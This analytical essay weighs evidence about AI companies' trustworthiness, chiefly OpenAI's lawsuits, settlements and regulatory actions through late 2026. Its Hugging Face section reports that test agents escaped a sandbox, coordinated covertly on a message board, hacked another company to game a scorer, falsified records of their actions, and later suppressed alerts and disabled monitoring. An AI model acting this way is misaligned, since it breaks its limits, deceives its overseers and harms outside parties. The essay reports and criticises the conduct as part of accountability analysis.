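Government buyers look at a company's past because they want the next contract to go well. US agencies grade their contractors in areas such as quality, schedule, cost control and management, traditionally on a five-step scale from exceptional to unsatisfactory. Contractors can comment on their grades. Officials consult the grades when choosing between later bids, usually for three years after a contract ends. The government began rewriting its procurement regulation in 2025, so some of these details may change.

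Under procurement law, officials may not rate a bidder favorably or unfavorably on past performance if it has no record. Observers of a new AI company should do much the same, starting from the base rate for comparable companies and not treating the lack of a record as evidence of good conduct.

The grades mostly measure competence, and a separate test covers integrity. Before awarding a contract, an official must determine that the company is "responsible," which includes having a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An agency can also debar a company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The grounds include a conviction, a civil judgment, or serious misconduct that more likely than not happened.

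Agencies may debar companies only to protect the government, not to punish them. Officials therefore assess whether the company is responsible now, which they call "present responsibility." They consider whether it reported the misconduct, cooperated, disciplined those involved, paid what it owed and improved its controls. A company that has done enough of this can stay eligible for contracts, or regain eligibility, even after a conviction.

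In November 2012, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014 in return for a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and corporate governance, with an independent auditor to check compliance. BP could then compete for federal contracts again, although its conviction stood.

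Excluding a large supplier leaves government buyers with less choice, which gives them another reason to forgive it. Only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models, so an agency may keep buying from one it has doubts about. A government contract is therefore weak evidence that an AI company is trustworthy.

### Six questions for an AI company's record

Prosecutors, courts and buyers differ in their purposes, but their rules yield six questions about any item in a company's past:

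1. How authoritative is it? A ruling follows a test of the evidence, and an admission goes against the company's own interest. An allegation has neither advantage.
2. How recent is it? Staff, leaders and controls change.
3. How similar is it to the conduct one wants to predict? Misconduct with the same cause is more likely to recur.
4. Are the same people in charge? Managers shape what employees think they can get away with.
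5. What has the company repaired? If it has done nothing, the cause is probably still there.
6. Compared with whom? Large and closely inspected companies collect more violations.

Authoritative evidence about AI companies is often scarce. Criminal resolutions are rare in every industry. Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted 34 corporate criminal matters that the department resolved in 2025, including five decisions not to prosecute. Since breaking a safety promise isn't necessarily illegal, many breaches will never reach a court, so observers have to rely on documents and testimony.

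Time limits of five and ten years don't help much with companies this young, because a ten-year window covers nearly all of OpenAI's history and a five-year window covers everything since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's index gives recent evidence double weight, which suits a fast-changing industry better.

Similarity is hard to judge when the harms are new, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot. The Justice Department's interest in root causes helps because different harms can have the same cause. If a company leaked private data because it launched a product before finishing its tests, the leak is relevant to whether it would release a dangerous model too early.

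A legal record also stays with a company more reliably than with the people who worked there. Under sentencing commentary in Justia's *Determining the Fine*, a company that buys only another's physical assets, and not its ongoing business, does not take on the seller's history. Similarly, AI companies sometimes hire a rival's staff without buying the rival, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection and licensed its models. If Inflection had had a record of misconduct, that record would probably have stayed with Inflection when the staff left. An observer should therefore check where the people responsible for an incident work now.

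It is hard for outsiders to verify that an AI company has fixed a problem. After an incident, a company may retrain its model or rewrite its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Neither step proves that the company has removed the cause of the incident. A new framework deserves little credit on its own, but it deserves more if independent testers have checked the fix or if the company has since delayed a profitable release because of the framework.

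Comparing AI companies fairly is also hard, because they have no common regulator as banks do, and their businesses differ. Google and Meta have long records of privacy and antitrust cases from advertising and social media, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell AI. The Justice Department's rule about affiliated companies helps somewhat. An antitrust ruling over Google's search engine is weak evidence about safety testing at Google DeepMind, which has its own managers, but it counts for more if the same senior executives made the final decisions on both.

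## What the private lawsuits against OpenAI show

Private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over its change of legal form, the writing it trained its models on, the deaths of several users and its hiring of rivals' engineers. Courts have made very few findings about whether the company did wrong, so most of what outsiders can learn from these suits comes from documents, testimony and OpenAI's replies.

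### Musk's claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that the gifts created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound OpenAI to use the money for its original nonprofit mission. At trial he claimed that OpenAI had breached this trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. A win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

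The rulings before the trial are better evidence on the merits than the verdict is. In November 2024 Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring during the case. She refused in March 2025 because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' e-mails "highly suggestive" but not enough on their own. Later in 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment on four claims, including fraud. At a hearing in January 2026 the judge said a jury would have to decide what Altman had promised, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). So a judge who had read much of the written evidence did not think it settled the matter for either side.

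Musk dropped the fraud claims on April 25, 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Those claims would have been the most direct test of candor, because fraud depends on whether someone knowingly said something false. Plaintiffs drop claims for many reasons, including to keep a trial simple, so their withdrawal is only slight evidence in OpenAI's favor.

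On May 18, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors evidently thought he knew, or should have known, about the events he complained of more than three years before he sued in 2024. This is mild evidence of OpenAI's candor, because it suggests the company did not hide its change of direction from him.

Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle in his planned appeal because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even a successful appeal would probably concern only when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. It would reopen the question of whether OpenAI broke its promise but would not settle it. Musk also has antitrust claims remaining from the same case,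 which could lead to a second phase in the trial court (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

### What the trial brought out

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion. The figure is uncontested, and outsiders would probably not have learned it without his testimony. It means that one of the people who decide how OpenAI balances its mission against growth has a very large personal interest in growth, though it doesn't show that he took anything unlawfully.

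The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses, including two former board members, testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that nothing supported Musk. The jurors never had to decide whom to believe, so there is no finding about anyone's honesty. Readers can still weigh the testimony in the transcript, and sworn statements tested by the other side's lawyers are better evidence than interviews.

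Musk competes with OpenAI, which makes his lawsuit harder to interpret. He launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before suing, and OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Some evidence fits that description. Gonzalez Rogers noted signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, and Musk later bid $97.4 billion for it. He also testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own.

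Musk is a rival of OpenAI and had reasons to sue whether or not it broke a promise, so the lawsuit itself is almost no evidence that it did. His motive does not affect the e-mails, diary entries and text messages shown in court, which people wrote years earlier for other purposes. It also helped bring them out, since few donors could have paid for three weeks of trial. The excerpts still need careful reading, because each side's lawyers chose the passages that suited them.

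### Rivals' suits over trade secrets and competition

xAI also sued OpenAI for stealing trade secrets, and that case ended quite differently. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed it for the second time. She said that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had pointed to things like OpenAI asking Li about past projects, which Lin considered "routine" parts of hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports.

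Lin's ruling is better for OpenAI's reputation than the verdict on Musk's donations, because Lin concluded that what xAI alleged did not amount to wrongdoing by OpenAI. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. Apple had filed its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI days earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). Apple, a former partner, has much less reason than Musk to sue out of spite, so its allegations deserve a fresh look even though xAI's failed.

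Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, also claims that Apple's deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone broke antitrust law. It settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept its claims against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports.

### Copyright

Copyright suits are the largest group. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers and book authors have also sued. They allege that OpenAI copied their work without permission to build products that compete with it. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

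Both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. OpenAI argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that training extracts patterns of language and facts, which nobody owns. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The expert also used prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles, and ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3 percent of their content. OpenAI adds that an economist it hired found no effect of ChatGPT on visits to the publishers' sites.

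The publishers instead cite the 10.8 million articles that they say OpenAI and Microsoft took, according to PPC Land. Both figures could be right, because the publishers are counting what went into the models and OpenAI is counting what comes out. OpenAI's figure also depends partly on its safeguards against copying. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chat logs from before it installed a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

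The Times argues that its case differs from two California cases that AI companies won on fair use, because ChatGPT's answers substitute for its journalism. The Justice Department has filed a brief on OpenAI's side. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that Stein would probably rule within months on whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. He has already thrown out some of the Times' claims, most recently in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

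American law is unsettled on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, lists three early decisions. The first went against Ross, a legal research company that had used Thomson Reuters' material. In the second, the court found that Anthropic's training was fair use. Meta won the third, but as Contreras reads the ruling, the judge thought that such training is usually not fair use and that the lawyers for the writers suing Meta had argued their case poorly.

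OpenAI lost a lawsuit in Germany in November 2025, when a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine songs and that ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. It rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models do not store particular training texts and that users are responsible for what they get the model to write. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and could appeal it. The ruling is one of the few findings against the company in a private suit, but it covers only nine songs and a disputed point of law.

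Even a sweeping defeat over fair use would reveal fairly little about how far to trust OpenAI. The company doesn't deny that its training data included news articles. A loss would show that it took a risk on unsettled law. Its main rivals took much the same risk, so the result could hardly help anyone choose between OpenAI and them.

### The dispute over evidence

OpenAI's conduct during the copyright litigation may prove more revealing than the copying. The authors suing OpenAI allege that it downloaded books from illegal websites, and in October 2025 a judge refused to strike that claim, according to Law360. OpenAI deleted two of the datasets at issue, Books1 and Books2.

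OpenAI first said it had deleted the pirated books because it was not using them. Later it said its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers secret. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the privilege, partly because it had made a "moving target" of its position, according to Sterne Kessler, a law firm. At a hearing in January, Stein said it was "not a good look" that the company had wavered, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But he reversed Wang's order in February, writing that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege," according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026).

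The messages will therefore stay secret unless something changes. That shouldn't count against OpenAI, because honest and dishonest companies alike protect what they tell their lawyers, and almost any legal department would have fought the order.

In a second, more serious dispute, the news publishers accused OpenAI in July 2026 of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. A lawyer for the Daily News said that OpenAI had been "making misrepresentations" for two years about its ability to search its training data and chat logs, and the publishers say that an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony contradicts what the company had told them. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was protecting its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). A law professor quoted by The Philadelphia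 Inquirer (2026) said such a motion is unusual. Unlike the fair-use question, it concerns whether OpenAI told the truth to people who had to rely on its word. A ruling for the publishers would be strong evidence that OpenAI was not candid, while one for OpenAI would count against the publishers' lawyers.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

OpenAI's rival Anthropic has paid far more over copyright than OpenAI has so far. In 2025 it agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, in the largest copyright settlement in any AI case. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages.

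Judged by court rulings alone, Anthropic's record on pirated books is worse than OpenAI's. A judge ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, and it then paid a very large sum to settle. Similar claims by authors against OpenAI are still allegations, partly because the case against Anthropic moved faster. Yvette Joy Liebesman, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, said the plaintiffs suing OpenAI are also positioning themselves for a settlement. If OpenAI did download pirated books, the two companies did much the same thing, and an observer who marks Anthropic down for it should expect to do the same to OpenAI.

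The size of the payment is a poor measure of guilt. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully infringes, so with half a million books, even a small chance of the maximum would have threatened Anthropic's survival. The settlement is also only about 0.16 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company by mid-2026. A rich enough company can treat such payments as a cost of moving quickly, so having paid once is little guarantee that it will act differently next time.

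### Deaths of users

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. They later also alleged that the company had relaxed its rules on how the model should handle conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its formal answer, the company said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use.

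In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more complaints in California on the same day, four of them over suicides, including those of Zane Shamblin and Amaurie Lacey. The next month the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. An anonymous website, The AI Beacon, counted 49 suits of all kinds against OpenAI by the end of April 2026 and found that none had ended in a clean ruling on the merits.

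OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Among that many people, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT always responded as well as a trained counselor. The fact that someone who died had been using ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence against the company.

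The conversations themselves are much better evidence because they show what the model wrote. Internal records could show what staff knew about such failures and when. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This was an important and fairly candid admission about competence, though it came only after a death had become public. The company introduced parental controls the following month. The most important question for predicting future releases is whether OpenAI knew of the weakness before it released the model, and only discovery or a trial is likely to answer it.

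If the Raines can prove that OpenAI relaxed its rules to keep people talking, the case would also bear on fidelity. OpenAI has always said that it puts safety first, and here it would have given up some safety to get people to use its product more.

### Suits against several companies at once

Two lawsuits in the autumn of 2026 each named most of the leading American AI developers as defendants. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

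On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely partly on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

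A company could hardly avoid both suits, since the subscribers object that AI leaders talked about slowing down and the nonprofits object that they haven't done so. Someone worried about AI risk might even count the conduct at issue in the subscribers' suit in the companies' favor. Neither suit is much evidence about OpenAI in particular, unlike California's suit against it over a July 2026 security breach. The nonprofits do raise a fair question about whether executives who warn of catastrophe while racing ahead mean what they say. That question applies to every defendant, perhaps most of all to those who have warned the loudest.

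### Which disputes reach a verdict

Court records are a skewed sample of disputes. Most grievances never become lawsuits, and suing requires money or a lawyer willing to take the risk. The Times had spent more than $28 million on its AI litigation by July 2026. A freelance writer with the same complaint would need to join a class action or drop it.

The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why the cases that reach trial are unusual too. Both sides save money by settling, so they should go to trial only when they disagree enough about who will win. Suppose that $100 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $8 million. The plaintiff sees a 60 percent chance of winning and will accept no less than $52 million (60 minus 8). The defendant sees a 40 percent chance of losing and will pay no more than $48 million (40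 plus 8), so they go to trial. If their estimates were 55 and 45 percent, the plaintiff would accept $47 million and the defendant would pay up to $53 million, so they would settle.

The two sides rarely disagree much about clear-cut cases, so those tend to settle and the close ones go to trial. Under Priest and Klein's assumptions, plaintiffs who go to trial win about half the time, regardless of the law or how badly defendants generally behave. The 50 percent figure depends on both sides having the same amount at stake. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any rate of plaintiff victories is possible when one side knows more than the other.

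OpenAI usually has more at stake in a lawsuit than the plaintiff does. Losing one copyright case, for example, would encourage dozens of other plaintiffs. Suppose that this effect raised the total cost of losing the case above to $300 million. OpenAI would then pay the $52 million that the plaintiff wants unless it thought its chance of losing was below about 15 percent. A company in that position goes to trial only when it is very likely to win, so its trial record will look excellent even if it often does wrong.

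Musk had the opposite incentives. Suppose both sides put his chance of winning at 50 percent, but a public trial was worth $20 million to him as a competitor. With the same $100 million at stake, he would want at least $62 million and OpenAI would pay at most $58 million. The case would go to trial even though both sides agreed on its strength. A Fortune analyst quoted by Goldman had expected a late settlement, and had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point."

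The number of suits against OpenAI mostly measures its exposure to litigation. Of the 49 suits in The AI Beacon's list, 34 included copyright claims, and many of those concern the same training runs. Musk and his companies account for several others. The total also depends on what is counted. Copyhype (2026) reports that nearly 400 local newspapers jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, which could count as one suit or as nearly 400 complaints. Copyright suits are also an industry-wide problem. According to UBC Wiki, 80 were active against AI companies in the United States in 2026.

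### Which suits reveal the most

The suits differ greatly in how much they can tell an observer about OpenAI. On the evidence available by December 2026, a reasonable order is:

1. **Musk's suit over the nonprofit.** It bears directly on fidelity, and it produced sworn testimony about candor as well. The lack of a ruling on the merits limits what anyone can conclude.
2. **The wrongful-death suits.** These bear mainly on competence, and OpenAI's admission about long conversations already counts for something. They would move to first place if internal records showed that managers knew of the danger and released the model anyway.
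3. **The dispute over evidence in the copyright cases.** So far it consists of accusations by opposing lawyers. A finding that OpenAI misled the court would outrank everything else here on candor.
4. **The copyright claims themselves.** The Munich ruling and the low rate of copying in OpenAI's chat logs say a little about competence. The rest is mostly a disagreement about law.
5. **The trade-secret suits.** xAI's failure is modestly reassuring about how OpenAI hires, and no court has tested Apple's claims.
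6. **The suits against the whole industry.** They give almost no reason to trust OpenAI more or less than the other defendants.

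## What regulators and attorneys general have alleged and found

Public officials have taken action against OpenAI too. Their most serious case concerns a July 2026 incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI admits the break-in, and the dispute is over how careful the company was beforehand and how open it has been since.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

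Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them as agents, which work through a long task without a person directing each step. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, a closed test environment, to keep them off the internet.

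OpenAI explained in a technical report that the agents escaped the sandbox and reached the internet through a flaw in software that served the test environment. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the platform's live systems and copied four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Because Hugging Face was the victim, his view is good evidence against a deliberate attack, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI was careless.

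The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

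The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified the record of their own actions on a small scale.

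OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the affair and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what is marked in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgments during editing. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

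The complaint is partly fair. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to give them more data, and METR calls OpenAI very forthcoming. But METR's account is strong evidence of what the agents did and contains very little about what managers did, which matters more for judging the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the wider investigations METR wants, which could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine whether training had rewarded the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

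### The warnings OpenAI missed

For managers' conduct, the best source is OpenAI's own report, which is unflattering:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the cyber test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **July 5:** Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a service in the test environment. They took it offline and began making repairs.
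- **July 7:** OpenAI restarted the cyber tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in.
- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

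The restart on July 7 is the most revealing item. Staff had found a serious compromise two days earlier, and OpenAI patched the known holes and continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how important the message board was. If so, they failed more in competence than in good faith. That is only slightly reassuring, because running a test safely includes getting warnings to the people who can stop it.

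OpenAI's candor after the incident looks better, with one exception. It disclosed the incident a day after it made the connection, and its later account was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI would probably not have published the June 27 decision if it were determined to hide its mistakes.

The exception is a July 28 update in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Yet the August report describes how agents running on a different internal model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The discrepancy may be innocent, since investigators may not have worked this out by July 28, or OpenAI may have treated two closely related models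 as one. Internal records from that week would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI says it shut down the research model that drove most of the attack, and on July 25 it stopped training that model and others derived from it. In the longer term, it plans to tighten security around tests, monitor agents more closely, train models not to cheat and set up a central process for handling incidents. It also reports that its ChatGPT setup can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. This should reassure ChatGPT's customers more than the owners of other websites, since OpenAI tests new models without all of those protections.

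METR did not check the repairs, so outsiders must mostly rely on OpenAI's account of them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed, in early October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for candor, but the disclosure suggests that the monitoring problem was bigger than the Hugging Face test.

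### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco. Bonta's office already had a supervisory interest in OpenAI because it had set conditions on its restructuring in 2025. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "on information and belief," a standard phrase for allegations a plaintiff believes but does not claim to know firsthand.

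The complaint rests on two laws. One of them, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent under this law, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A win for Bonta would therefore not by itself prove that the company lied.

The other law covers public nuisances, meaning conditions that harm or endanger a whole community. California cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

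Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the unlawful ones. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article based on the complaint, reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. Outsiders would probably learn more from an order about how OpenAI runs its tests than from a penalty of either size.

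OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The complaint mixes statements with very different support:

| Statement in the complaint | Status | Support |
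|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Admitted | OpenAI's report, with METR's account agreeing |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs | Largely admitted | OpenAI concedes missed signals, but not disregard for safety |
| Agents compromised OpenAI's own systems | Admitted | OpenAI's report |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | Documented by others | METR's count |
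| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Alleged admission | Bonta's account of what OpenAI told the state |
| Agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information | Alleged | Bonta attributes the discovery of such attacks to OpenAI and third parties |
| OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public | Only alleged | Bonta's comparison of its promises and its conduct |
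| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Only alleged | OpenAI says it engaged constructively |
| OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety | Only alleged | Bonta's inference from the events |

The figure of 80 is more credible than an ordinary allegation because OpenAI knows what it told the state and could easily expose a misquotation. Pusateri did not dispute the number in the replies that Boone and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quote. The figure's meaning is much less clear, since "lost control" could describe another incident like the Hugging Face hack or a brief visit to a forbidden website. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and OpenAI says it has searched millions of past runs for misbehavior. A company that searches that hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't,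 so marking OpenAI down for the count alone would reward rivals for not looking.

The charge of misleading assurances matters more for judging candor. Bonta says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while its staff had evidence that neither was good enough. Testing this requires the date of each promise. Promises made after late May 2026, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet, deserve the closest reading. Headwaters Wire reports a related charge about fidelity, that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. A court could test that claim fairly directly by checking the framework's text against OpenAI's internal records.

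Parts of the complaint also need checking. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's account, its own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and an exchange with Hugging Face then confirmed the link. The difference is small, and in both versions OpenAI found out about a week after the attack ended.

### The subpoena dispute

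In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office then served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). Headwaters Wire dates the subpoena to September 30. Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days later. The state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

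Lawyers often argue for weeks over how much a subpoena covers, so a slow or partial answer is weak evidence of wrongdoing. It would be much worse if OpenAI had a list of incidents ready and withheld it from the state. No judge has ruled on this.

OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts under terms it had set, but if Bonta is right, it gave much less to an official who could set the terms. Being open only on its own terms would make OpenAI less candid than its publications suggest. The firing of three safety researchers in October, which one of them links to contact with METR, is a reason to ask how far that openness went.

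### Suits by other states

Before Bonta sued, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI demanding more details of the break-in, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported in August. Most of the states' lawsuits concern ChatGPT's effect on users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly alleging that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety and falsely assured users that its product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). The complaint refers to two shootings whose suspects reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI told Action News Jax that its models had repeatedly encouraged both suspects to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police.

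On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

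Eight suits filed on the same day over the same conduct provide little more evidence than one suit would. None of these cases has produced a ruling on whether OpenAI did what the states allege.

### Earlier inquiries and their outcomes

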